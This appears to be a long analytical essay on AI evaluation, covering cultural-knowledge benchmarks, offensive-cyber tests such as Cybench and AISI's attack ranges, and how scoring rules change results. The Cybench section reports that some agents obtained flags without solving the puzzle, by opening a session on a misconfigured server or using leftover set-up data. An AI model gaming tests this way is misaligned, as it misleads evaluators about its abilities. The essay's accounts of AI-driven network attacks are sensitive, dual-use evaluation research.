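Anthropologists have long had to study groups whose beliefs they couldn't look up in an answer key. In the 1980s they developed cultural consensus theory, which estimates the key from people's answers. It first measures how far each pair of people agree across all the questions. People who agree with most of the others receive a high competence score, and the consensus answer to question $m$ is an average that gives them more weight:

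$$\tilde{y}_m = \frac{\sum_n c_n R_{nm}}{\sum_n c_n},$$

where $R_{nm}$ is person $n$'s answer and $c_n$ is that person's competence. CulturalBench uses a simpler version of the same idea, in which each annotator has one vote and four votes settle the matter.

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the theory to ten language models, using questions about values from a survey of people in ten countries. On some subjects, models had higher competence scores than the countries' inhabitants. As Pothugunta and Lalor point out, a high score only means that a model is closer to the majority pattern. It doesn't show that the model understands a country better than the people who live there. A model trained on many people's text is less likely to deviate from the majority than an individual Greek, whose answers reflect personal opinions and experiences.

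They then compared agreement among the models with agreement among people. In five ethnically diverse countries, the models' consensus on religious values matched the human consensus on every question, but a single shared pattern explained 17 percentage points more of the variation among the models than among people. On science and technology, the models' consensus matched the human one on only 36% of questions, but the models still agreed with one another more than people did. On happiness in the less diverse countries, the models agreed with one another less than people did.

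Some extra agreement is expected because sixty sets of answers from ten models can hardly vary as much as a national survey. The comparison also concerns values, while CulturalBench is mostly about customs. But it points to something that a test scored on majority answers can't measure, which is whether a model knows where a country's people disagree and roughly how many are on each side. A model that gave the majority's view on religion would get full marks on a test like CulturalBench even if it wrongly estimated that nearly everyone shared that view.

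The agreement rule makes this harder to notice because it removes the questions on which people differ most. The rule is a sensible way to get a reliable answer key, but it means that a high score is evidence about the settled part of a culture and provides little information about the disagreements within it.

### English and local languages

All of CulturalBench's questions are in English, so a low score on Ethiopia can't be due to a model's poor Amharic. But some knowledge is hard to separate from the local language. A form of address may have no English equivalent, and a model may have learned about a custom mostly from texts in that language.

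*BLEnD*, a 2024 benchmark, has 52,600 question-answer pairs about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, in 13 languages. Models answer some questions by choosing an option and others by writing a short answer. The short-answer format prevents models from guessing among options that sound right for the country.

Models did better on cultures with a larger presence online. On short-answer questions, GPT-4's scores for its best and worst cultures differed by 57.34 percentage points. Models did better in the local language than in English when that language had a moderate or large amount of digital text, but did better in English when it had little, as with Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese.

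So English works well for testing what a model knows about places whose languages it handles badly. For places such as China, an English test may underestimate what the model could tell a local user. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's models scored below GPT-4o on Chinese culture, since the test wouldn't have counted any advantage they had in Chinese. For a user in Addis Ababa who writes in Amharic, an English score is likely to be too high, however much the model knows.

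*BLEnD* covers about a third as many countries and regions as CulturalBench but in much greater depth, averaging more than 3,000 question-answer pairs per place. BLEnD is better suited to comparing a model's knowledge of two countries, while CulturalBench is better suited to finding countries that models know little about.

### Knowing a custom and acting on it

A person who can list the rules of Japanese etiquette may still offend a host by failing to notice when a rule applies. Language models can have the same problem, because a model may encode a norm without relying on it (*The Culture Within*, 2026). CulturalBench can't detect this problem because every question names the culture and asks about the custom directly.

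Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested models' knowledge and behaviour separately. In their test, a model reads a conversation containing clues to the user's country, then answers a question about a picture, such as what the temperature is. A user who mentions buying a thermometer on Fnac.com, a French shopping site, presumably wants the answer in Celsius, while an American user wants Fahrenheit.

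The builders chose units of measurement because each country has a standard, so the correct answer doesn't depend on a vote. But they left Britain out of the questions on distance and room size because people there mix metric and imperial units.

With one clue, the models could name the user's country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost always right. They were much less reliable at using the right unit, even though they knew which units each country uses. The gap nearly disappeared in the best models when they were told to work out the user's background before answering. So the models had the knowledge and could combine it, but often didn't do so unprompted. Miao and colleagues tested fairly small models, and the gap was narrower in the larger ones, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

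Getting along with people takes much more than choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to advice. Its 3,323 norms include some that apply to everyone, such as the ban on torture, and others that belong to one culture. Six of the 21 models tested were at least 97% accurate at telling the two kinds apart. But when those six assessed false statements about the norms, 40–42% of their responses were harmful by the paper's definition, meaning that the model accepted the mistake or added a new one.

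That figure is probably too high. Some of the false statements attribute one country's custom to a neighbour, and neighbours often share customs. For example, the benchmark assigns to China the norm that diners must not stand their chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, but Japan has the same taboo. If a statement attributed it to Japan, a model that agreed would be right, but its response would be scored as harmful. GPT-5.5 both wrote the statements and graded the responses, so it could easily have missed such cases.

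Liang and colleagues also found that models' mistakes changed with the format. When shown a norm on its own, many models wrongly treated universal norms as local. When asked about one country at a time, they made the opposite mistake and linked local norms to too many countries, in the worst case for 33% of those norms. Some of those answers may again have been correct. CulturalBench's Hard version also asks for separate judgments, but there models tended to accept too few answers. A model's answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about a culture evidently depend on more than its knowledge of that culture.

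## Offensive cybersecurity: Cybench and the step from puzzles to attacks

Cybench checks whether an agent submits the right hidden string, called the flag, so no vote is needed to settle the answer. An agent that submits the right flag has very probably found a security flaw and used it. Few expert-level tests have such a clear sign of success. It is less clear what this success shows about real attacks, because breaking into a company involves many tasks that solving a puzzle doesn't.

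### Forty puzzles from four contests

Capture-the-flag contests are a common way to teach and test security skills. Organisers usually publish a set of puzzles, and teams race to solve as many as they can. Zhang and colleagues took 17 of Cybench's tasks from a contest run by the company Hack The Box, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert in Hong Kong. They chose contests from 2022 to 2024 that professionals enter, and sorted the tasks into six categories.

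| Category | Tasks | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 16 | Recovers a message or key from flawed encryption |
| Web security | 8 | Exploits a weakness in a web application |
| Reverse engineering | 6 | Works out what a compiled program does |
| Forensics | 4 | Recovers hidden or deleted information from files or network traffic |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | Solves unusual puzzles that fit nowhere else |
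| Exploitation | 2 | Takes control of a program or machine |

Cryptography puzzles make up 40% of Cybench's tasks, so an agent could score 40% without solving anything else. Only 5% of the tasks test taking control of machines, and no category covers moving from one machine to another through a network. Anthropic supplements Cybench with its own network challenges because it thinks they come closest to real operations.

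One task from the Hong Kong contest has a website whose login page asks for a username, a password and several one-time codes. The agent gets a copy of the site's source code with a dummy flag, while the real flag is on a separate server. By reading the code, the agent can find that one file reveals the username and password, and that a mistake in another lets a visitor bypass the codes. It must then use both flaws on that server to get the real flag.

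The agent works in a container, a sealed-off virtual computer with common security tools. It can reach the server only through a private network, much as an outside attacker would. Zhang and colleagues had to fix two flaws in this arrangement. The server originally ran in the same environment as the agent, which let one agent open a session on it without solving the puzzle. Another agent recovered a flag from data left over from the set-up. As with RE-Bench, someone still has to check how an agent earned its score.

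### Subtasks and first solve time

In 2024 most of the tasks were too hard for any model, and a score of 0 doesn't distinguish an agent that almost succeeded from one that never started. Zhang and colleagues therefore broke each task into subtasks, a series of questions that lead to the flag. The login task has five. GPT-4o answered four correctly, which earned it 0.8 for the subtasks. It also got full credit for the guided task because it correctly answered the last question, which asks for the flag.

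GPT-4o failed to identify the file that contained the mistake, but the next question named that file, so GPT-4o could carry on as if it had found the mistake on its own. A guided score is useful for seeing where an agent gets stuck, but it doesn't measure what the agent could do alone. An agent can also answer many of the questions without being close to the flag. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the subtasks, more than any other model, but got the flag in only 10% of the tasks even with this guidance.

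Zhang and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by its first solve time, the time the first human team in the contest needed to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Each is the fastest time among hundreds or thousands of teams, so it is a poor guide to how long an ordinary professional would take. Some of the times are estimates. The organisers announced the first solutions to the login task 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest, but Zhang and colleagues recorded 52 minutes because they assumed the task had come out with a second batch of puzzles at the four-hour mark.

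### From 11 minutes to every task tested

In the 2024 experiments, eight models made one attempt at each task without subtasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks, seven of the 40. At least one model solved 73% of the tasks with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, but no model solved any task with a longer first solve time. The hardest task had a first solve time 136 times as long as the 11-minute limit.

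The software around the models limited their performance somewhat. An agent had at most 15 turns and could see only its last three commands and their results. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models a more flexible terminal and counted the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20%, but GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%. GPT-4o often left out the character that ends a command in that terminal, a mistake that has little to do with security.

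By early 2026 the best models were solving nearly everything. The table gives pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, for Anthropic's models.

| Model | February 2026, 37 tasks | April 2026, 35 tasks, grading corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 100% |

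Opus 4.6 has two reported pass@1 scores on Cybench, 93% and 100%. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gave the 93%. It also reported 100% for pass@30, which counts a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. In the later system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that grading errors had marked some successful submissions as wrong. The 100% pass@1 score comes from an online summary of that card, which lists the corrected scores.

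The second set of results also covers two fewer tasks. Even if Opus 4.6 had failed both every time, leaving them out would have raised its score only from 93% to about 98%, so some of the rise must come from the grading or from new runs. Comparing a submitted string with the correct one is among the simplest ways to score a task, but it still went wrong often enough to change the results.

Mythos Preview attempted 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks ten times each and succeeded every time. Anthropic left out the other five because of infrastructure problems. Those five may differ from the rest, since puzzles that need complicated server setups are harder to run. Published solutions could also have been in Mythos Preview's training data.

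But leaked solutions are unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because models have improved on other puzzles too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own set of puzzles at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

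### The same challenges with a chatbot and with an agent

A model that can solve security puzzles may still be of little use to a person who can't. The research organisation RAND tested this in a trial that AISI commissioned, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of challenges. Only half could use AI models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

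The differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for more technical participants. Because such a trial has to divide participants by skill and by access to AI, its groups are fairly small, and it could easily miss a moderate benefit. The results are better evidence that chatbots didn't turn novices into capable attackers than that they didn't help at all. Half of the participants with AI also had a model refuse at least one request.

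RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had up to eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process had hung.

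The later study used newer models and let them run commands themselves. A chatbot's user has to understand its advice, type the commands and work out what went wrong, and a novice can fail at any of these steps. RAND's comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes, but that matters little for judging what a novice can now do. Almost no one in the trial could solve the harder challenges, and now anyone able to install Claude Code probably could.

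The speed may be slightly overstated, because at least one run did not start from a fresh target. Sperisen and colleagues noticed one model using progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. They warn that attackers could likewise exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. Nobody was defending the systems in these challenges, so the results don't show whether a novice with an agent could break into a company that was actively defending itself.

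### What a puzzle-solver already knows

Someone who plays capture-the-flag knows where to attack and knows that a way in exists. Zhang and colleagues gave every Cybench task a program that verifies it can be solved. The login task has only eight files, and a player who finds nothing in them knows to look again. A real intruder has to choose a company, find out which of its systems are exposed, and decide when to give up on a system that may have no usable flaw.

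Security researchers also distinguish between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected about fifteen security benchmarks and found that they mostly measure exploitation, and that many describe the flaw to the model in advance. On a combined index of these tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI was much less sure how much the model had improved at finding flaws, because no benchmark for finding them in source code still separated the best models.

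Evidence from real software was mixed. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws on record at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to the programme, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, heavily checked data-transfer software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

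Tests on real software can still cover fewer flaws than they appear to. Anthropic gave models 50 groups of crashes in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's usual protections removed, and asked them to use one to take control of the program. Each model made 250 attempts. Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models, but almost all of its successful attempts used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes it started from.

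When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did best, exploiting four different flaws while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one. Sonnet 4.6 did better than it had before the removal. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two best flaws but couldn't exploit them, and improved once it had to look for others. A test with one obvious flaw to target can therefore underestimate a model that recognises the flaw but lacks the skill to exploit it.

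### Attacks with many steps

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an attacker has to reach a goal, such as taking over the whole network. AISI built two. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to fully controlling it. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, and the attack takes seven steps.

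Completing a long sequence of steps is much harder than completing any one of them. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and gets only one try at each will complete all 32 about 19% of the time, because $0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$. In practice agents can try again, but each attempt uses tokens, and they have to remember what they have found on other machines.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. A larger budget also helped, in a log-linear way, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16. A line through its two averages is

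$$\text{steps} \approx 9.8 + 6.2\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{T}{10\text{ million}}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. If the line continued, Opus 4.6 would need nearly 400 times the larger budget to average all 32 steps. Two points are a poor basis for such a forecast, but they show how quickly the cost grows when an attacker relies on tokens alone. On the other hand, spending more tokens takes money but no technical skill.

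Counting steps also overstates progress. The best run in the study completed 22 of 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours for those steps, or 43% of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

Two months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts with the same limit of 100 million tokens. By then, AISI estimated that the task would take a human 20 hours. The model averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18, so when the model failed, it usually stopped well short of the end.

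In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial system in three of ten. With ten attempts each, the rise from three to six on the company network could be luck. The three successes on the industrial system are more informative, because no model had completed it before.

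In the same report, GPT-5.5 was much more reliable on long, self-contained puzzles than on the ranges, which require a sequence of linked tasks. AISI estimates that six of its puzzles would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under a tight token limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. It completed the company network in only three of ten attempts and, according to Epoch AI, never completed the industrial one.

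### Defenders and alarms

AISI's first two ranges left out most of what a company does to protect itself. The agent started with access to the network, nobody tried to stop it, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it was not sure about well-defended ones.

Whether defenders notice an attack could make a large difference. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which found that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open ranges from June, agents also left warning signs. They could exploit real flaws in websites and change their methods to get past some defences, but they overlooked less visible ways in and varied a lot from run to run.

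*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) put AI defenders into the simulated networks. Without them, AI attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, attackers failed to take over any of the 15 machines in a military scenario within 48 minutes. In a business scenario, they needed three times as long and took over 45% fewer machines. The effect depends on the network, and two scenarios are too few to show its usual size. Still, they show that success on an undefended network may be a poor guide to how the same attack would fare against an active defender.

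Some human contests already include opponents. In attack/defence contests, each team attacks the others while protecting its own copy of the same systems. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) used this format to compare AI agents as attackers and defenders. Anthropic entered Claude in a 2025 student contest in which the organisers attacked the teams' networks live, and Claude came tenth of 28. The organisers attacked Claude less aggressively than the human teams, so its rank probably overstates its ability. A live opponent makes a test more realistic but less repeatable, because the score depends on the opponent's skill and effort.

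### A network with no planted way in

AISI built harder ranges after April, in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route through it. An agent therefore lacks one of a puzzle-solver's main advantages, knowing that a way in exists. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

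According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

This is much stronger evidence of an ability to attack than any Cybench score, but no security team was watching, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public version will do in cybersecurity. That was the right choice for measuring the model's ability, but the result therefore doesn't show what an ordinary user could get the model to do.

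The 12 successes also come from a single network, so they can't show how many others the model could get into.

Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, uses a wider range of targets. Its FrontierCyber tasks involve current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on medium ones from 15% to 30%. On Zero Energy, the rate for the same two models had risen from 0% to 100%. The tasks differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but GPT-6 Astra evidently still fails against many real products. Those failures are less of an obstacle to a criminal who will take money from any company, and can move on to another, than to a spy who wants one company's secrets and has to get past whatever that company uses.

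## How the scoring rule changes the result

A scoring rule determines how many attempts a model gets and how much credit it receives for partly correct work, so the same performance can score high or low depending on the rule. Claude Opus 4.6's first two Cybench scores were 93% for single attempts and 100% for the best of 30. They differed partly because of grading errors, but such scores can differ widely even when the grading is perfect.

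### All-or-nothing scoring

Under an all-pass rule like Harvey's, a model that gets each of a task's $n$ parts right with probability $q$, independently of the others, passes the task with probability

$$q^n.$$

Small error rates compound quickly. A model that meets each criterion 95% of the time would pass 81% of tasks with four criteria, but only 7.7% of tasks with 50. Improving by four points per criterion, to 99%, would raise its pass rate on the 50-criterion tasks about eightfold, to 61%.

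o1 scored 89.6% on the Easy version of CulturalBench and 61.4% on the Hard version, which counts a question as correct only if all four of its judgements are right. This rule may explain much of the gap. If errors are independent, a model that gets each judgement right about 88.5% of the time will get all four right about 61.4% of the time, since $0.885^4 \approx 0.614$. A model could therefore score far lower on the Hard version even if it never guessed on the Easy one.

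The need to get four judgements right can't fully explain the results. Chiu and colleagues found that o1 scored 45.5 points lower on questions with several correct answers than on those with one, though both kinds require four judgements. People scored only 6.1 points lower.

Real errors are rarely independent, which can change the pass rate a great deal. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks with 50 criteria each and misses 250 criteria, or 5%. It passes no tasks if it misses two or three criteria on every one, but passes 95 if all 250 misses fall in the same five tasks. The 7.7% figure applies if the misses are scattered at random.

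In Vals AI's November 2026 test on Harvey's legal tasks, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria. With about 60 criteria per task, randomly scattered errors would give a pass rate of about 10%, but the model passed 27%, so its errors must have been clustered. (Differences in the number of criteria per task would also raise the pass rate somewhat.)

Failed criteria are likely to cluster because of how Harvey writes them. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a contract review for an acquisition, graded on 57 criteria. The criteria cover nine legal issues, and each issue has four to nine criteria on points such as how serious it is and what the buyer should do about it. An agent that overlooks one issue fails several criteria at once, even if its work on the other eight issues is perfect.

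Grupen and colleagues defend the all-pass rule by calling a report that finds only eight of ten risks "materially incomplete". This is a good argument when every criterion is essential. But Harvey's criteria also cover formatting choices, and a partner can fix a badly formatted table in a minute.

An all-pass rule is easier to justify when the rubric lists only a few essential requirements. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) applies one to 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its rubrics include only requirements without which the task would be incomplete, about four per task on average. For Harvey's tasks, Artificial Analysis reports the all-pass score alongside how often a model misses no more than one or two criteria, which gives a better idea of how much a lawyer would have to fix.

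Grading mistakes also have a larger effect when rubrics are long. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of accounting work, compared its AI judge with the majority vote of three experts. The judge rejected 21 of the 820 criteria that the experts considered met, or 2.6%. If such mistakes were independent, the judge would fail about 30% of perfect answers on a rubric with 14 criteria, and nearly 80% on one with 60.

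Those figures are probably too pessimistic, because a judge is more likely to make a mistake on an ambiguous answer than on a perfect one. When Vidgen and colleagues had a different AI judge grade the 480 reference answers written by their experts, it found that the answers met every criterion. Still, a benchmark builder who reports an all-pass score should also report how often the judge fails good answers.

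### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a task one time in ten has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts. Opus 4.6, which has a perfect pass@30 score on Cybench, may therefore still fail some of the tasks nine times out of ten.

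The opposite measure, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, which is $p^k$ for a single task. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights successfully 70% of the time. In three attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 34% chance of succeeding all three times.

Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every task and scored the runs in several ways.

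| Model | Single attempts that pass (pass@1) | Tasks passed at least once in eight (pass@8) | Tasks passed all eight times (pass^8) | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 34.1% |

These models are no longer current, but the table shows why the pass@k formula applies only to individual tasks. Applied to Gemini 3 Flash's average of 24%, the formula would predict a pass@8 of 89%, far above the actual 36.7%. The model passed 13% of the tasks every time and failed 63% every time, so extra attempts made a difference only on the remaining tasks, roughly a quarter of the total.

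Testers usually estimate pass@k from a larger number of runs. If a model succeeds in $C$ of $N$ runs on a task, the standard estimate is

$$1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}},$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain at least one success. With two successes in ten runs, for example, the estimate of pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or 53%. With no successes it is zero for every $k$, though *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the true chance of success may not be zero.

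According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), pass@k comes from HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems. It suits programming because a computer can test each attempt and keep one that works. Pass@k is a fair measure of usefulness when success is easy to recognise and failures do little harm. An intruder usually knows immediately when an attack has worked, although a failed attempt may alert the defenders. A client who receives 30 draft contracts would have to pay a lawyer to read them to find out which are sound.

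Without a reliable way to pick the correct answer, extra attempts soon stop helping. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as models produced more answers. But success levelled off at around 100 attempts when the final answer was chosen by majority vote or a scoring model. A majority vote can't find a correct answer that appears only rarely.

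*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows mathematically that an imperfect checker works almost as well as a perfect one for a few attempts, but imposes a ceiling when there are many. Suppose the checker accepts correct answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. However many attempts the model makes, the chance that the user ends up with a correct answer can't exceed

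$$\frac{p\tau}{p\tau+(1-p)f}.$$

If a model is right one time in ten, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, the ceiling on accuracy is 69%. Pass@30 for the same task is 96%. If the model is right one time in a hundred, the ceiling falls to 17%, because the checker accepts about five wrong answers for every correct one. Pass@k is therefore most misleading on the hardest tasks, where it also raises a model's score the most.

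For an agent that works unsupervised, pass^k is more informative. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) groups its 544 questions into families of four and counts a family as reliably solved only if the model answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts. A model that is right 99% of the time would meet this strict standard on only about 85% of families, if its errors were independent.

The choice of measure can also change which model comes first. In Benchek and colleagues' accounting test, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria (56.4%), Muse Spark 1.1 had the best pass@8 (21.5%) and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best pass^8 (2.6%). The last two leads are weak evidence because the test has only 160 tasks. Muse Spark's lead over Fable 5 on pass@8 is about two tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.6% is about four tasks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a real reversal,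 in which training can make a model more likely to solve problems on the first attempt but reduce the share it can solve at least once in 256 attempts.

### Partial credit

Benchek and colleagues chose the average share of criteria met as their main score because it separates models that complete most of a task from those that fail outright. An all-pass rule can't separate models that all score zero. When Artificial Analysis first ran Harvey's tasks, 13 models scored zero under that rule, although most of the models tested met a majority of the criteria. Partial credit also shows progress earlier. A model that improves from meeting 30% of the criteria to 80% may still pass no tasks, so under an all-pass rule its later successes will seem sudden.

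But partial credit can make inadequate work look good. In Harvey's acquisition task, a report that missed one of the nine legal issues entirely could still meet 84% to 93% of the criteria, even if that issue was the one that should stop the deal. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) notes that when criteria are weighted equally, several minor ones can together outweigh an essential one, and overlapping ones can reward the same point more than once.

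Experts can instead give important criteria more weight. *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of financial research, reports the share of its 701 criteria that a model meets, a score that weights the criteria by importance, and the share of questions on which the model meets every criterion. Readers can compare the three to see whether a model's failures are minor.

Changing the weights often has little effect on how models rank. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, tried several alternative weightings, and no model moved by more than one place. *LabInstruct* (2026), which tests AI-generated videos of laboratory procedures, found that different formulas changed the scores more than the ranking. The choice of weights therefore matters more for deciding whether any model is good enough than for picking the best one.

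Medical schools face the same choice when they score questions with several true-or-false parts. *Measurement precision at the cut score in medical multiple choice exams* describes a compromise used in Switzerland, where students get a full point for judging every statement correctly and half a point for judging more than half correctly. The table applies this rule to CulturalBench's Hard version, assuming that o1's errors are independent, and also includes a hypothetical program that answers "false" to everything.

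| Scoring rule | o1 | Always "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgements that are correct | about 88.5% | about 73% |
| Swiss rule | about 77% | about 46% |
| All four judgements correct | 61.4% | 0% |

The program does well on single judgements because most questions have three false options and one true one. This is a good reason for Chiu and colleagues' strict rule, since a model should not get credit for knowledge it doesn't have, and it makes 88.5% on each judgement less impressive than it seems.

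The scoring rule can also determine almost the whole result of tests taken by people. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* applied many published scoring methods to dental students' answers to multiple-select questions. The average score per question ranged from 0.02 under a method with a heavy penalty for guessing to 0.96 under the most generous method.

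Continuous scores, such as those on RE-Bench, record improvements that fall short of a pass mark, as DeepSeek-V3's did. But averaging them can hide differences between agents. An agent that scores 0.5 on every task has the same average as one that matches the reference solution on half of them and scores 0 on the rest. Because RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, an exceptional result on one task can also make up for failure on another.

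### Rubrics against preferences

These rules all assume that someone can say in advance what a good answer contains. For legal writing, the main alternative is to have experts compare pairs of documents, as LegalBench2 does.

Good evidence supports using detailed rubrics. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, reports that AI judges did better with criteria written for the task than with general ones. One judge's grades, given generic instructions, had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.08 with legal experts' grades. But good rubrics take a lot of work to write. For one Chinese legal benchmark, each task and its rubric took about three hours of expert time.

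*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with preferences on 30 realistic legal tasks from Harvey. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. The same group used both methods, but each lawyer used only one on any given task.

To compare the two methods fairly, Yang and colleagues needed a standard of quality that didn't depend on either. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", and varied their instructions about qualities such as precision and depth of analysis to produce each level. They then checked how well each method ranked the documents in the intended order.

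| | Rubrics | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| How often the better document won (chance is 50%) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Individual lawyers chose the document meant to be worse about a third of the time, but their preferences look almost perfect by rank correlation because it pools them. Each pair of quality levels on each task received an average of 17 preferences. If each preference had a 66.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling helps much less when lawyers use a rubric that misses the qualities that distinguish the documents, because they will all miss the same qualities.

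The rubrics seemed to miss many differences in quality. When Yang and colleagues compared documents of different quality on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. For example, if a rubric gave a point for mentioning a contract's expiry date, both documents might earn it. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria concerned qualities that the instructions had varied, but they mainly covered completeness. Rubrics that picked up more of the differences might therefore have done better.

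Length is a more serious problem. The document meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have had a nearly perfect score. Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping the excellent document in 300 pairs, replacing the weaker one with a new, longer version, and having 12 of the lawyers judge the pairs again. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

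Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length with a simple model. They assume that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes:

$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L, \qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L.$$

$L$ is the part of the advantage associated with length and $Q$ is the rest, both in percentage points. Solving the equations gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$, so about 66% of the original advantage is associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

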